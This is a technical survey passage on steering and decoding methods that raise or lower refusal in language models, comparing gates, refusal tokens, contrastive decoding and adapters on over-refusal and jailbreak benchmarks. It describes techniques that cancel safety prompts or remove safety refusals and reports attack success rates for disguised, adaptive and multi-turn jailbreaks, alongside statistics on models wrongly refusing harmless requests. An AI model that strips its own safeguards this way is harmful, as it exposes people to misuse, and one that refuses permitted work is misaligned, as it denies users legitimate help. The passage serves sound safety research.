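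On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set rose from 57.3% to 82.6%. Compliance with harmful requests on JailbreakBench stayed at 10%, and the competition maths score barely changed, at 31.6% compared with 31.8%. On Llama-2-7B, compliance with the OR-Bench requests rose from 14.8% to 78.4%, although compliance with harmful requests on another test rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

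A justified refusal and a false one can have identical wording, so the energy function has to detect whether the request was harmful from the information about the request that remains in the activation. It learns to do this from a fixed dataset, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge limits how well it can adapt to adversarial prompts unlike those in training.

### Comparing gates and steering towards an alternative

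*ALTSTEER*, published in August 2026, addresses when to steer and what kind of reply to steer towards. Kwon and colleagues first compared three gates on datasets that they hadn't used to build the gates. CAST's gate opened for many maths problems. The Latent Guard gate, which compares each request's activations with those typical of harmful and harmless requests, stayed closed for many harmful prompts.

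Their own gate measures how well the request's activations line up with a refusal direction, averaged over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(h_l, v_l)

The gate opens when s(x) is positive. On Llama-3.1-8B, it opened for 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests it opened for were harmful. Averaging over layers was important for Qwen2.5-7B, where a gate based only on the steered layer opened for nearly every request.

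The 95.9% figure partly reflects the mix of requests in the test, about 39% of which were harmful. The results imply that the gate opened for about 2% of harmless requests. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, as might be true in ordinary use, about 27% of the requests that opened the gate would be harmful.

The gate also responds most to requests that the model already tends to refuse, so it may well stay closed for a harmful request that the model would answer. ALTSTEER therefore changes how the model refuses more than how often it refuses. On the largest harmful test set, Llama refused 74.9% of requests without steering and 73.8% with it.

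To change the form, Kwon and colleagues contrast refusals that explain themselves and suggest a safe alternative with bare refusals of the same requests. They remove the part of the resulting vector that lies along the refusal direction. During the reply, the push towards refusal shrinks and the push towards an alternative grows:

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T))

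Here i is the position of the current token and T is the maximum reply length of 512 tokens. On Llama, the strength for refusal falls from 1.5 at the start to 0.75 by token 128, while the strength for the alternative rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

The share of harmful requests for which Llama offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of those alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Since alternatives became much more common, the share of all replies that offered an alternative containing harmful information rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives to 84.3% of harmful requests, and steering left this almost unchanged at 83.1%.

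### Feedback and one-off calculations

Most of the methods above (CAST, the GCAV rule, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer) calculate the push from an activation and apply it without checking afterwards whether it had the intended effect on the margin.

Suppose the request with log-odds of −1 gets the calculated push of 6.4, but the later layers respond only half as strongly as expected. The margin then reaches 0.6 instead of 2.2. A feedback controller would measure the margin again, find it 1.6 too low and add another 3.2 to α, which would bring the margin to 1.4. Two more rounds would bring it to 1.8 and 2.0. Each check requires another run through the layers after the push.

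*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses feedback of this kind in models that control robots. At each time step, the error is the target value minus the measured value. In one task, the target height is twice the starting height. The paper notes that a constant strength often makes the robot worse at its task, because the strength doesn't change with the environment.

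Energy-based steering partly adapts its strength to each request. It recalculates the gradient at every token, so the gradient reflects how earlier steps have affected the text. But it takes only one step per token and has no target value to show whether that step was large enough.

Kwon and colleagues tested a version of ALTSTEER that uses feedback. At every token, it measures how closely the activation aligns with the refusal direction. As the alignment grows, it pushes less towards refusal and more towards an alternative. On two sets of 100 harmful requests, the model both refused and offered an alternative in 97 and 83 cases, compared with 96 and 80 for the fixed schedule. These differences are too small to show that feedback helped.

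PID Steering takes its name from the proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard feedback device in engineering. The controller combines the current error e, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error:

u = K_p e + K_i Σe + K_d Δe

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the weight of each term. In Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, layers take the place of time, and the error at layer k is:

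e(k) = μ_target(k) − μ_source(k)

The two terms are average activations over two sets of prompts, such as harmless and harmful ones. The error is therefore a vector with thousands of components that describes two datasets, whereas a margin is a single number that describes one request. If the error were zero, the two averages would be equal, but a particular request might still not have the chosen margin.

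The researchers use some feedback when building the vectors, because they measure the source average at each layer after steering the earlier ones. With only the proportional term, part of the initial error persisted through the layers. Adding the sum of past errors removed this error but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. Once the vectors are built, however, a request with a margin of −4 gets the same added vectors as one with a margin of 3. The experiments with this method include removing safety refusals.

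### Detectors on unfamiliar requests

Feedback can correct the steering strength, but it can't correct a decision to steer the wrong request. A gate's accuracy depends on its detector, and the failures on maths problems and images all came from requests unlike those used to build the detector.

Canesse and colleagues tested this with requests designed to be hard to tell apart. For each model, they started from 50 harmful requests that it had actually answered. They wrote 19 variants of each, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless look-alikes. Half of the look-alikes kept the structure of the original, and the other half reused its alarming words. The table gives the refusal rates for two models, with the matching values of d′, which measures how well a model separates the two groups:

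| Method | Llama 8B: harmful | Llama 8B: look-alikes | Llama 8B: d′ | Gemma 4B: harmful | Gemma 4B: look-alikes | Gemma 4B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 2.9% | 1.4 | 18.2% | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| Constant strength | 88.4% | 52.2% | 1.1 | 87.1% | 71.6% | 0.6 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 29.2% | 1.4 | 58.5% | 23.2% | 0.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | 1.6 | 87.6% | 13.3% | 2.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 26.2% | 1.8 | 65.8% | 5.2% | 2.0 |

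Constant steering reduced d′ on both models. CAST refused far fewer look-alikes than constant steering did, but compared with no steering, it separated the two groups no better on Llama and worse on Gemma. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer improved the separation on both models, so a graded strength can do more than move the threshold. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Canesse and colleagues started from requests that the unsteered models had answered, which lowers those models' d′.

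Even the better detectors made many mistakes on Llama, where AlphaSteer caused the model to refuse about a quarter of the look-alikes and AdaSteer about a third. Most of the refusals that AlphaSteer added on Llama were of harmless requests with the same structure as a harmful one, while alarming words were the bigger problem with CAST on Gemma.

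## Controlling refusal through output probabilities

Gates and steering vectors act inside the model. Other methods leave the activations alone and change how the software picks the next token from the model's output. They differ mainly in how they identify refusal tokens.

### A token that stands for refusal

The simplest of these methods uses the special tokens that Jain and colleagues introduced in *Refusal Tokens* (December 2024). Their fine-tuned model starts each reply with a refuse token or a respond token, and the software picks the refuse token only if its probability p is above the operator's threshold T.

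This removes the problem of choosing a list of refusal words, because one token now stands for all of them. The refusal metric becomes the log-odds of that token, and the rule is to refuse when:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] > log [ T / (1 − T) ]

With T = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero. Lowering T to 0.1 makes it −2.2, so the model also refuses requests it would probably have answered. Adding 2.2 to the refuse token's logit and taking the more probable of the two tokens gives the same decisions.

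Jain and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Lowering the threshold raises the refusal rate for both groups, so varying it traces out a trade-off curve. Drawing the curve takes little compute because, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out, each prompt needs to be run only once.

Like a constant steering strength, the threshold only selects a point on the curve. The shape of the curve depends on training, which is why borderline examples matter. These are harmless requests that look like ones the model should refuse, paired with normal answers. Without them, the model could learn to give a high refuse probability to every request that sounds alarming.

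A second version has five refuse tokens, for requests that are unsafe, incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond the model's abilities, or that treat the model as a person. Each token can have its own threshold, so an operator could be strict about unsafe requests and lenient about incomplete ones. Steering an ordinary model seems to offer less choice, since Joad and colleagues found that steering along different refusal directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

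Training with category tokens may change that. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama-3 8B model trained this way and found separate directions for the categories in its residual stream. They turned the directions into steering vectors and used a linear probe to decide whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. They also trained a single intervention that mixes the directions, and it worked on other versions of the same architecture without further training. Both methods reduced over-refusal and increased refusal of harmful requests across several benchmarks.

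### Subtracting the effect of a safety prompt

Most models have no refuse token, but contrastive decoding finds the refusal tokens by comparing two sets of outputs for the same text. The original technique subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, because some errors are more common in small models.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, compare a model with itself. Their method, SelfCD, runs the model once with a system prompt that emphasises safety and once without. If z_safe and z_plain are the two sets of logits, the new logits are:

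Δ = z_safe − z_plain

z_new = z_safe − αΔ

Setting α = 1 cancels the safety prompt's effect and leaves z_plain. Shi and colleagues recommend α = 2.5, which gives z_plain − 1.5Δ. Suppose the logit of "I" exceeds that of "Sure" by 3 with the safety prompt and by 1 without it. With α = 2.5, the difference is 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −2, so "Sure" becomes more likely than "I", although "I" was more likely both with and without the safety prompt.

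Across eight models, the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts was 37.2% with the safety prompt, 20.5% without it and 4.8% with SelfCD. About half of the improvement therefore came from dropping the safety prompt, which needs no special decoding. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions with alarming words, the corresponding rates were 29.6%, 14.7% and 6.7%.

The XSTest result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Shi and colleagues compared values of α on the same prompts. Llama-2-7B refused 19.2% of them at α = 2, 10.0% at 2.5 and 17.2% at 3, so the choice of α made a large difference.

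They also compared replies to harmful requests with and without SelfCD and judged them nearly equal in safety. Later tests found a clear loss.

### Adding refusal from a safer model

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, push the other way, to stop adversarial prompts from getting harmful answers. They ask the model 36 harmful questions, keep the replies that refuse, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. The copy serves as a safety expert. For the first two tokens of a reply, the software combines the probabilities of the original model and the expert:

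p_new = p + α (p_expert − p)

The method considers only tokens that rank high in both the original model and the expert, and it sets α to 3. Suppose the probability of "Sure" is 60% in the original model and 45% in the expert, while the probability of "I" is 20% in the original and 35% in the expert. The formula lowers "Sure" to 15% and raises "I" to 65%, so the reply opens with "I" even though "Sure" is more likely under both models.

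Six kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded against Vicuna-7B between 40% and 100% of the time. With SafeDecoding, none succeeded more than 9% of the time, and generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2.

In 31 of 250 replies, however, the model first refused and then agreed to help. The success rates come from a keyword search that counts any reply with a refusal phrase as a refusal, so the search could miss these replies. A separate GPT-4 judge rated the harm of Vicuna's replies from 1 to 5. The average was at most 1.44 for each kind of prompt, which suggests that few replies were seriously harmful.

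SafeDecoding requires both models to use the same tokens. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) remove this requirement with AlignBeam. It turns a safe model's 50 most probable tokens into text, looks up the matching tokens in the other model's vocabulary, and mixes the two sets of probabilities. By default it does this for the first six tokens of three candidate replies, then has a judge model pick the safest reply.

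AlignBeam used a safe model with 3 billion parameters to increase refusal in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training. Llama's refusal rate rose from 17.5% to 94.4% on harmful AdvBench requests, from 11.0% to 22.3% on harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest. Chawla and colleagues count the XSTest rate as over-refusal, but they list 450 prompts, the size of the full suite, and 200 of those are unsafe. Many of the added XSTest refusals may therefore be correct.

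The mixing weight was a weak control. Refusal of harmful requests stopped rising at a weight of about 0.5, and over-refusal on OR-Bench stayed near 20% at every weight tested. The choice of safe model probably matters more. AlignBeam takes about twice as long as normal generation with one candidate reply and five times as long with three.

A maths model had the same problem as SafeDecoding. With six mixed tokens, it would begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens.

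### Choosing the sign at each token

SelfCD subtracts refusal on every request, while SafeDecoding adds it. Always adjusting in the same direction can reduce either over-refusal or compliance with harmful requests, but tends to make the other worse. Qi and colleagues address this with adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), which chooses between adding and subtracting at each of the first ten tokens.

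AdaCD runs the model on the request alone, which gives probabilities p, and again with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", which gives probabilities q. The refusal profile is the softmax of the difference between the two sets of logits:

r = softmax(z_q − z_p)

The profile is a set of probabilities, largest for the tokens that the instruction favours most. Asking the model directly to refuse gives a cleaner profile than asking it to be safe. On Qwen3-8B, AdaCD's average over-refusal rate was 7.9% with the refusal instruction and 9.6% with a prompt that put safety before helpfulness.

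Two tests determine the sign. Let y be the most probable token under the instruction to refuse.

1. **Agreement ratio:** AdaCD finds the rank of y in the model's ordinary probabilities p and calculates 1/rank. The ratio must be at least λ.
2. **Confidence test:** The highest probability in p must be at least λ times the probability of y in q.

If the token meets both conditions, AdaCD adds the profile. Otherwise it subtracts it:

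p_new = q ± αr

Qi and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and α to 4.5. The results don't add up to 1, but the method only uses them to find the token with the highest value. The formula starts from q, although their published figures for the Call of Duty question come from subtracting the profile from p.

With λ = 0.9, the agreement test requires both runs to have the same top token, because the ratio can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

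The Call of Duty question shows why the second test is needed. The model's ordinary top token was "I", at 60.80%. If the instruction to refuse also made "I" the top token, at 95%, AdaCD would subtract the profile, because 0.608 is less than 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the ordinary probability of "I" had been 99%, AdaCD would have added the profile. In effect, the method treats a refusal as justified only if the model gives it a high probability.

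The ablation results fit this reading. Llama-3 8B refused 67.2% of the OR-Bench requests without AdaCD, 65.0% with only the agreement test, 36.2% with only the confidence test, and 30.9% with both.

Subtraction can also produce nonsense by ranking some very improbable tokens first. Without a probability cut-off, one reply to a question about killing time at an airport began "Airort delays K". AdaCD therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's ordinary probability. For the Call of Duty question, the cut-off is 0.61%, which keeps "Kill" (0.87%) and drops "Sure" (0.41%). The usual cut-off in contrastive decoding is 10%, which would leave only "I", "As" and "It".

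### How AdaCD compares

Qi and colleagues averaged refusal rates over three sets of harmless requests (XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest) and three sets of malicious ones. The table includes two versions of AdaCD with a fixed sign. It also includes SSD, a relative of SafeDecoding that uses a safety-trained expert, and Surgical, which removes a single refusal vector from the activations. All figures are percentages:

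| Method | Llama-3 8B: harmless | Llama-3 8B: malicious | Gemma-2 9B: harmless | Gemma-2 9B: malicious | Qwen3-8B: harmless | Qwen3-8B: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 32.57 | 99.28 | 41.21 | 99.71 | 14.77 | 99.44 |
| SSD | 71.97 | 99.94 | 40.90 | 99.94 | 16.17 | 99.83 |
| Surgical | 21.75 | 96.32 | 34.86 | 97.21 | 10.80 | 98.00 |
| SelfCD | 19.94 | 91.51 | 36.45 | 94.54 | 8.67 | 93.38 |
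| Always add | 56.56 | 99.60 | 56.22 | 99.94 | 31.34 | 100.00 |
| Always subtract | 10.02 | 95.40 | 28.08 | 98.36 | 6.38 | 98.67 |
| AdaCD | 16.62 | 99.10 | 32.98 | 99.87 | 7.89 | 99.68 |

On Llama-3, AdaCD cut over-refusal from 32.57% to 16.62%, while refusal of malicious requests barely changed, from 99.28% to 99.10%. SelfCD and Surgical reduced over-refusal less and lowered refusal of malicious requests more. Llama-3's d′, which measures how well a model separates malicious requests from harmless ones, was 2.9 without intervention, 3.3 with AdaCD, 2.6 with Surgical and 2.2 with SelfCD. These values are rough, because when a refusal rate is near 100%, a handful of requests can change d′ noticeably.

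Switching the sign explains only part of AdaCD's lead over SelfCD. On all three models, always subtracting AdaCD's profile produced less over-refusal and more refusal of malicious requests than SelfCD did. The more direct instruction and the filter on improbable tokens probably also contribute. The switch then recovers most of the lost safety but adds some over-refusal.

The averages don't show a small drop in Llama-3's refusals of malicious requests because they give each malicious set equal weight, although AdvBench, with 520 requests, is much larger than the others. AdvBench refusals fell from 98.85% to 97.31%, or from 514 requests to 506. Over all three sets, the number of malicious requests the model didn't refuse rose from about 7 to 14 out of 820. Over-refusal also remains common on hard cases. Gemma-2 with AdaCD still refused 62.6% of the OR-Bench requests.

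A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of adversarial prompts. The malicious sets contain plainly worded requests, and the unmodified models already refused at least 99% of them on average. If an adversarial prompt gets a model to open with "Sure", the instruction to refuse will probably favour a different token. The two runs then disagree, so AdaCD subtracts refusal. AdaCD can preserve a refusal that the model was already confident about, but its rule cannot correct this kind of harmful compliance, which SafeDecoding targets.

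### Output control and activation steering

The methods need different kinds of access and preparation:

| Method | Access while the model runs | Preparation | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens | Probability of the first token | Fine-tuning the model | Almost none |
| SafeDecoding | Probabilities from two models | Fine-tuning a copy | 3–7% |
| SelfCD | Logits from two prompts | A system prompt | About 100% |
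| AdaCD | Logits from two prompts | A system prompt | 2–5% |
| Surgical | Activations | A vector from example prompts | 1–3% |

Contrastive decoding doesn't require knowledge of a model's layers, so the same code can work with different architectures. It still needs the logits at each step and control over which token comes next, so a customer whose interface returns only finished text can't use it. Refusal tokens require the developer to train the model, but the developer could then offer the threshold to customers as an ordinary setting.

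SelfCD and AdaCD both run the model twice for each token they adjust. SelfCD does this for the whole reply, which doubles the time. AdaCD stops after ten tokens, so a reply of 200 tokens needs ten extra runs. Extending AdaCD to the full reply lowered over-refusal by at most about one percentage point on each model. Activation steering with a fixed vector adds one simple operation per layer and is about as fast as AdaCD, but someone must first compute the vector and choose a layer.

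The refuse token's threshold is the easiest control to interpret because it is a probability, while steering strengths have no common scale. The threshold still needs tuning for each model, since two models can assign different refuse probabilities to the same request. AdaCD is harder to adjust than a threshold or a steering strength, because λ sets both of its tests and raising α strengthens both the additions and the subtractions.

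Contrastive decoding lets a researcher inspect the content of the intervention by listing the tokens that gain most from the instruction to refuse. For Llama-3, these include "Sorry" and "Refusing". For Qwen3, Qi and colleagues found many Chinese words for refusal, which a list of English openings would have missed. A steering vector, by contrast, has thousands of components, and translating it into words takes extra analysis that may not work.

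However, output control is more limited than steering in how it can change a reply. AdaCD can only choose among tokens to which the model already gives some probability. If the model gives "I" a 99.9% probability as the first token of a false refusal, every other token falls below the 1% cut-off, and the reply has to begin with "I". Steering changes the activations before the model computes these probabilities, so it can make a different opening likely.

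## The cost in refused harmless requests

Steering a model towards refusal usually makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. How many more harmless requests it refuses depends on the steering strength, and could also depend on the steering vector. Models refuse for many reasons, so a vector built from one kind of refusal might not change how the model responds to most harmless requests.

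### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested this possibility on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They built 11 refusal directions from four public datasets:

- Six directions came from safety and policy refusals, such as those of hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
- Two came from requests beyond the model's abilities, including ones that treat it as a person.
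- Two came from requests that were incomplete or too ambiguous to answer.
- One came from XSTest.

Each direction is the difference in means between 32 requests of one kind and 32 harmless ones. On Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions for different kinds of request was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions built from different samples of the same kind had average similarities of at least 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds. Subject matter alone doesn't explain them either, since every kind covered many subjects. Most of the directions use the same pool of harmless requests, which probably makes them look more alike.

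To compare the directions in use, Joad and colleagues assembled 200 test requests in four equal pools: harmful requests that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones that it answered, harmless ones that it refused, and harmless ones that it answered. By design, the model therefore starts with a refusal rate of 50% on both harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the rates after steering for five of the directions:

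| Direction built from | Gemma: harmful | Gemma: harmless | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| XSTest | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 97% | 88% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Ambiguous requests | 96% | 93% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 90% |
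| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 65% | 70% | 50% | 47% |

On Gemma, both refusal rates were at least 92% for all 11 directions. A model that refuses nearly everything scores about 50% on the balanced test, the same as guessing.

### What happens at moderate strength

Any direction that makes a model refuse everything will produce the same two rates, so results at saturation can't show whether one direction is better than another. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they note that the curves "remain distinguishable at moderate strength". Their results for Gemma at four strengths show how much the choice of α matters. Each cell gives the range over the 11 directions:

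| α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 83–87% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 58–79% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 50–74% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 50–55% |

Steering at α = 10 achieves nearly all of the increase in refused harmful requests. Raising α to 30 changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by between −2 and +6 percentage points, but increased the rate for harmless requests by 14 to 53 points. The separation between harmful and harmless requests, d′, fell for every direction, from 2.0–2.5 to 1.1–2.2, so the stronger steering made refusal less selective as well as shifting its threshold.

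The main results for Gemma use α = 100. This seems far stronger than necessary, since α = 10 was already enough for ten of the 11 directions to meet Joad and colleagues' target of 90% refusals on harmful prompts.

Many of Gemma's original false refusals were probably borderline and disappeared when the researchers ran the model again. Otherwise, a push towards refusal at α = 10 would have lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests from 50% to 20–29%. The table for Llama supports this explanation, because it lists refusal rates of 44% and 26% without any steering. Even these figures are uncertain, since they imply an accuracy of 59% and the table lists 71%. The experiment therefore shows clearly how refusals of harmless requests differ between stronger and weaker steering, but not how they differ between weak steering and none.

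Some of the replies counted as refusals are also milder than an outright refusal. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of the XSTest replies where the annotators agreed with each other. Where they disagreed, the judge could count a request for more detail as a refusal. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked.

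### Why different directions have similar effects

Two steering vectors can point in quite different directions and still have the same effect on the margin. Suppose the margin responds only to movement along one unit vector w. A steering vector v of length one then changes the margin in proportion to α(w · v), and the rest of v has no effect. If two such vectors both have w · v = 0.7, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, they shift every margin by the same amount even though their cosine similarity is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

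A vector with w · v = 0.35 would need twice the strength for the same shift. This fits the pattern on Gemma, where directions built from safety refusals saturated at lower strengths than those built from unclear requests.

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found more evidence of a shared component. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. Steering with the average of just ten top features also raised both refusal and over-refusal.

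The parts of the directions that differ seem to affect how refusals are worded. When Gemma was steered along the "person" direction, built from requests that treat it as a person, all 25 sampled refusals cited its nature or abilities. With the general safety direction, all 25 cited harm or ethics. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the "person" direction replied that it wasn't capable of stealing. With the direction built from incomplete requests, the model said it didn't understand the question. The effect was weaker on Llama, where safety was still the most common reason under the "person" direction, at 48%.

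Joad and colleagues also rewrote the 32 requests used to derive a safety direction, keeping their topics but inviting refusals based on the model's abilities. Steering Gemma with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals that cited its abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites they tried had no such effect. The choice of direction therefore gives an operator some influence over the content of wrongful refusals, but much less over how many users are wrongly refused.

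### One control or several

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both produce it and suppress it. In place of a single steering vector, they add a combination of k directions:

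h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + ... + α_k v_k

If a behavior needs t directions, control should improve as directions are added, up to t, and then level off. Wang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, one direction worked nearly as well as five. Three ways of extracting that direction gave different results. All three of the resulting directions worked on Qwen, and two worked on Llama.

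By contrast, even five directions didn't reliably control "refusal in general contexts", where a model declines a harmless question because it has been instructed to refuse everything. On Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and suppression failed throughout. On Qwen, suppression made many replies incoherent.

This is mostly compatible with the finding that each of 11 directions, several unrelated to safety, can make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues base their single control on experiments that induce refusal, while Wang and colleagues' negative result comes largely from experiments that suppress it. When Joad and colleagues tried suppression, they too found that some non-safety refusals survived the removal of a safety direction.

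The two kinds of direction in the study by Wang and colleagues differ in where they come from as well as in the type of refusal. The safety directions come from activations at the end of a request, before the model replies. The general ones come from activations at the end of a finished reply, so they may capture what a completed refusal looks like more than the decision to refuse.

The study's test of inducing refusal used only harmless questions and counted every coherent refusal as a success. The test therefore shows that one direction is enough to cause over-refusal, but it can't show whether any direction increases refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of harmless ones.

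### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models should also decline some questions because they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these refusals with safety refusals in 213 matched sets of four requests. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The person may be fictional, so no answer exists, or real and private, so the model shouldn't answer. For each version, the set includes a similar request that the model can safely answer.

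At the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The paper also splits each direction into a shared part, of length 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no further evidence, because they follow from the cosine c:

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular directions would have a "shared part" of 0.71. The similarities are higher than most that Joad and colleagues found, but they come from the best-matching layer and from requests with the same topic and format.

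A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In the refusal-tuned version of Llama, steering along either refusal direction made the model refuse answerable requests of both kinds. Steering meant to prevent misuse may therefore also make a model refuse ordinary factual questions.

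According to the paper, the model first commits to refusing, then specifies the reason in later layers. The paper suggests that selective control would have to target those later layers, but does not test this. The experiments on Indian-language requests give some reason for doubt, because steering late in the network restored refusal much less often than steering early. Late interventions may be better at changing the stated reason than the decision.

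In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) added a third reason for declining, an ambiguous question. They built a direction for each reason from 64 pairs of requests that share a template. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear.

The directions were tested on Qwen3-4B, with 128 new pairs for each reason for refusal. Adding a direction at some of the middle layers made the model decline more of the ambiguous and unanswerable questions, but also more of the answerable ones. The safety direction only increased refusals of harmless requests, because the unsteered model already refused every harmful request in the test. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of refusal.

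At the same strength, directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets. They raised both wanted and unwanted refusals, so they are not necessarily more selective.

Together, the four studies support the view that refusal has a large shared component, which makes a model more likely to decline, and smaller components that reflect the reason for refusing. They differ mainly on how large the shared component is, and none found a direction that increases justified refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests.

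### Comparing steering with prompts and trained adapters

A refusal vector is one of several ways to reduce harmful replies, so the number of harmless requests it makes a model refuse is best compared with the number refused under the alternatives. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared several defences in *Constitutional Adapters*, mainly on Qwen3.5-4B. They chose their refusal vector, a difference in means, using the refusal metric and the three conditions from 2024. Only 23 of 288 candidates met those conditions. They also tested a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests and another that summarises Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

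The adapters are small trained additions to the model. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the constitution, and a similar number based on a handbook that covers careful work but not ethics. They trained one adapter on each set, then subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to cancel the effects of style and format. None of the training text contained harmful requests or adversarial prompts.

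One version, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), makes a small change to some of the model's weights. The other, a ReLU steer, changes activations:

f(h) = max(0, w · h + b) v

h ← h + α [f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Here f_C comes from the constitution text and f_K from the control text. Training determines w, b and v at each layer. The first factor in f acts as a gate that is zero for some activations and grows with w · h for others.

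The next table gives the results without a defence and the change, in percentage points, with each one. The adapter columns average three training runs. The misuse rows give the share of harmful goals for which the model provided substantive help:

| Test | No defence | Refusal steering | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | LoRA adapter | ReLU adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: one disguised request (four kinds) | 34.9% | −24.0 | −21.9 | −23.4 | −30.9 | −23.4 |
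| Misuse: repeated, adaptive attempts | 44.3% | −40.6 | −18.1 | −25.4 | −41.2 | −30.5 |
| Misuse: gradual escalation over many turns | 99.2% | −8.3 | −3.2 | −0.6 | −23.9 | −15.3 |
| Misuse: approach through related topics | 95.0% | −6.9 | −4.9 | −3.3 | −36.2 | −44.0 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 5.0% | +10.1 | +5.3 | +8.0 | +19.3 | +20.8 |
| Coding tasks solved | 45.8% | −1.9 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −20.8 | −7.7 |
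| Correct tool use | 78.3% | −0.9 | −1.4 | −6.7 | −14.3 | −13.1 |

Refusal steering did about as well as the system prompts against single disguised requests. It had a clearer advantage when another model kept revising the request after each failure, and it held up better in long contexts. When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the harmful request, the benefit of the prompts shrank and eventually became negative. Steering acts at every token, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to a distant instruction.

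Refusal steering did almost nothing to stop the two multi-turn attacks, which still succeeded about 91% and 88% of the time. It slightly lowered the second attack's success, but that may not reflect refusal, because adapters trained only on the careful-work handbook lowered it by a similar 3 to 9 points. The full adapters did much better, though they still failed more often than not.

Across two tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench's hard set, refusal steering and the adapters raised the rate of refusing harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. On XSTest alone, refusal steering raised it from 5% to about 15%. The adapters' effect was less predictable, since three training runs of the LoRA adapter added 7, 16 and 35 points. The model already refused 76.4% of the requests in OR-Bench's hard set, so no defence could raise the rate there much further.

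Refusal steering had almost no measurable effect on coding or tool use, whereas the LoRA adapter cut the model's coding score by nearly half. Over-refusal can account for part of a loss like this. Lowet and Kurzeja report that LoRA adapters trained directly on the chat model, instead of on its base version, often refused the coding tasks outright. None of the defences did much damage to general knowledge or grade-school maths.

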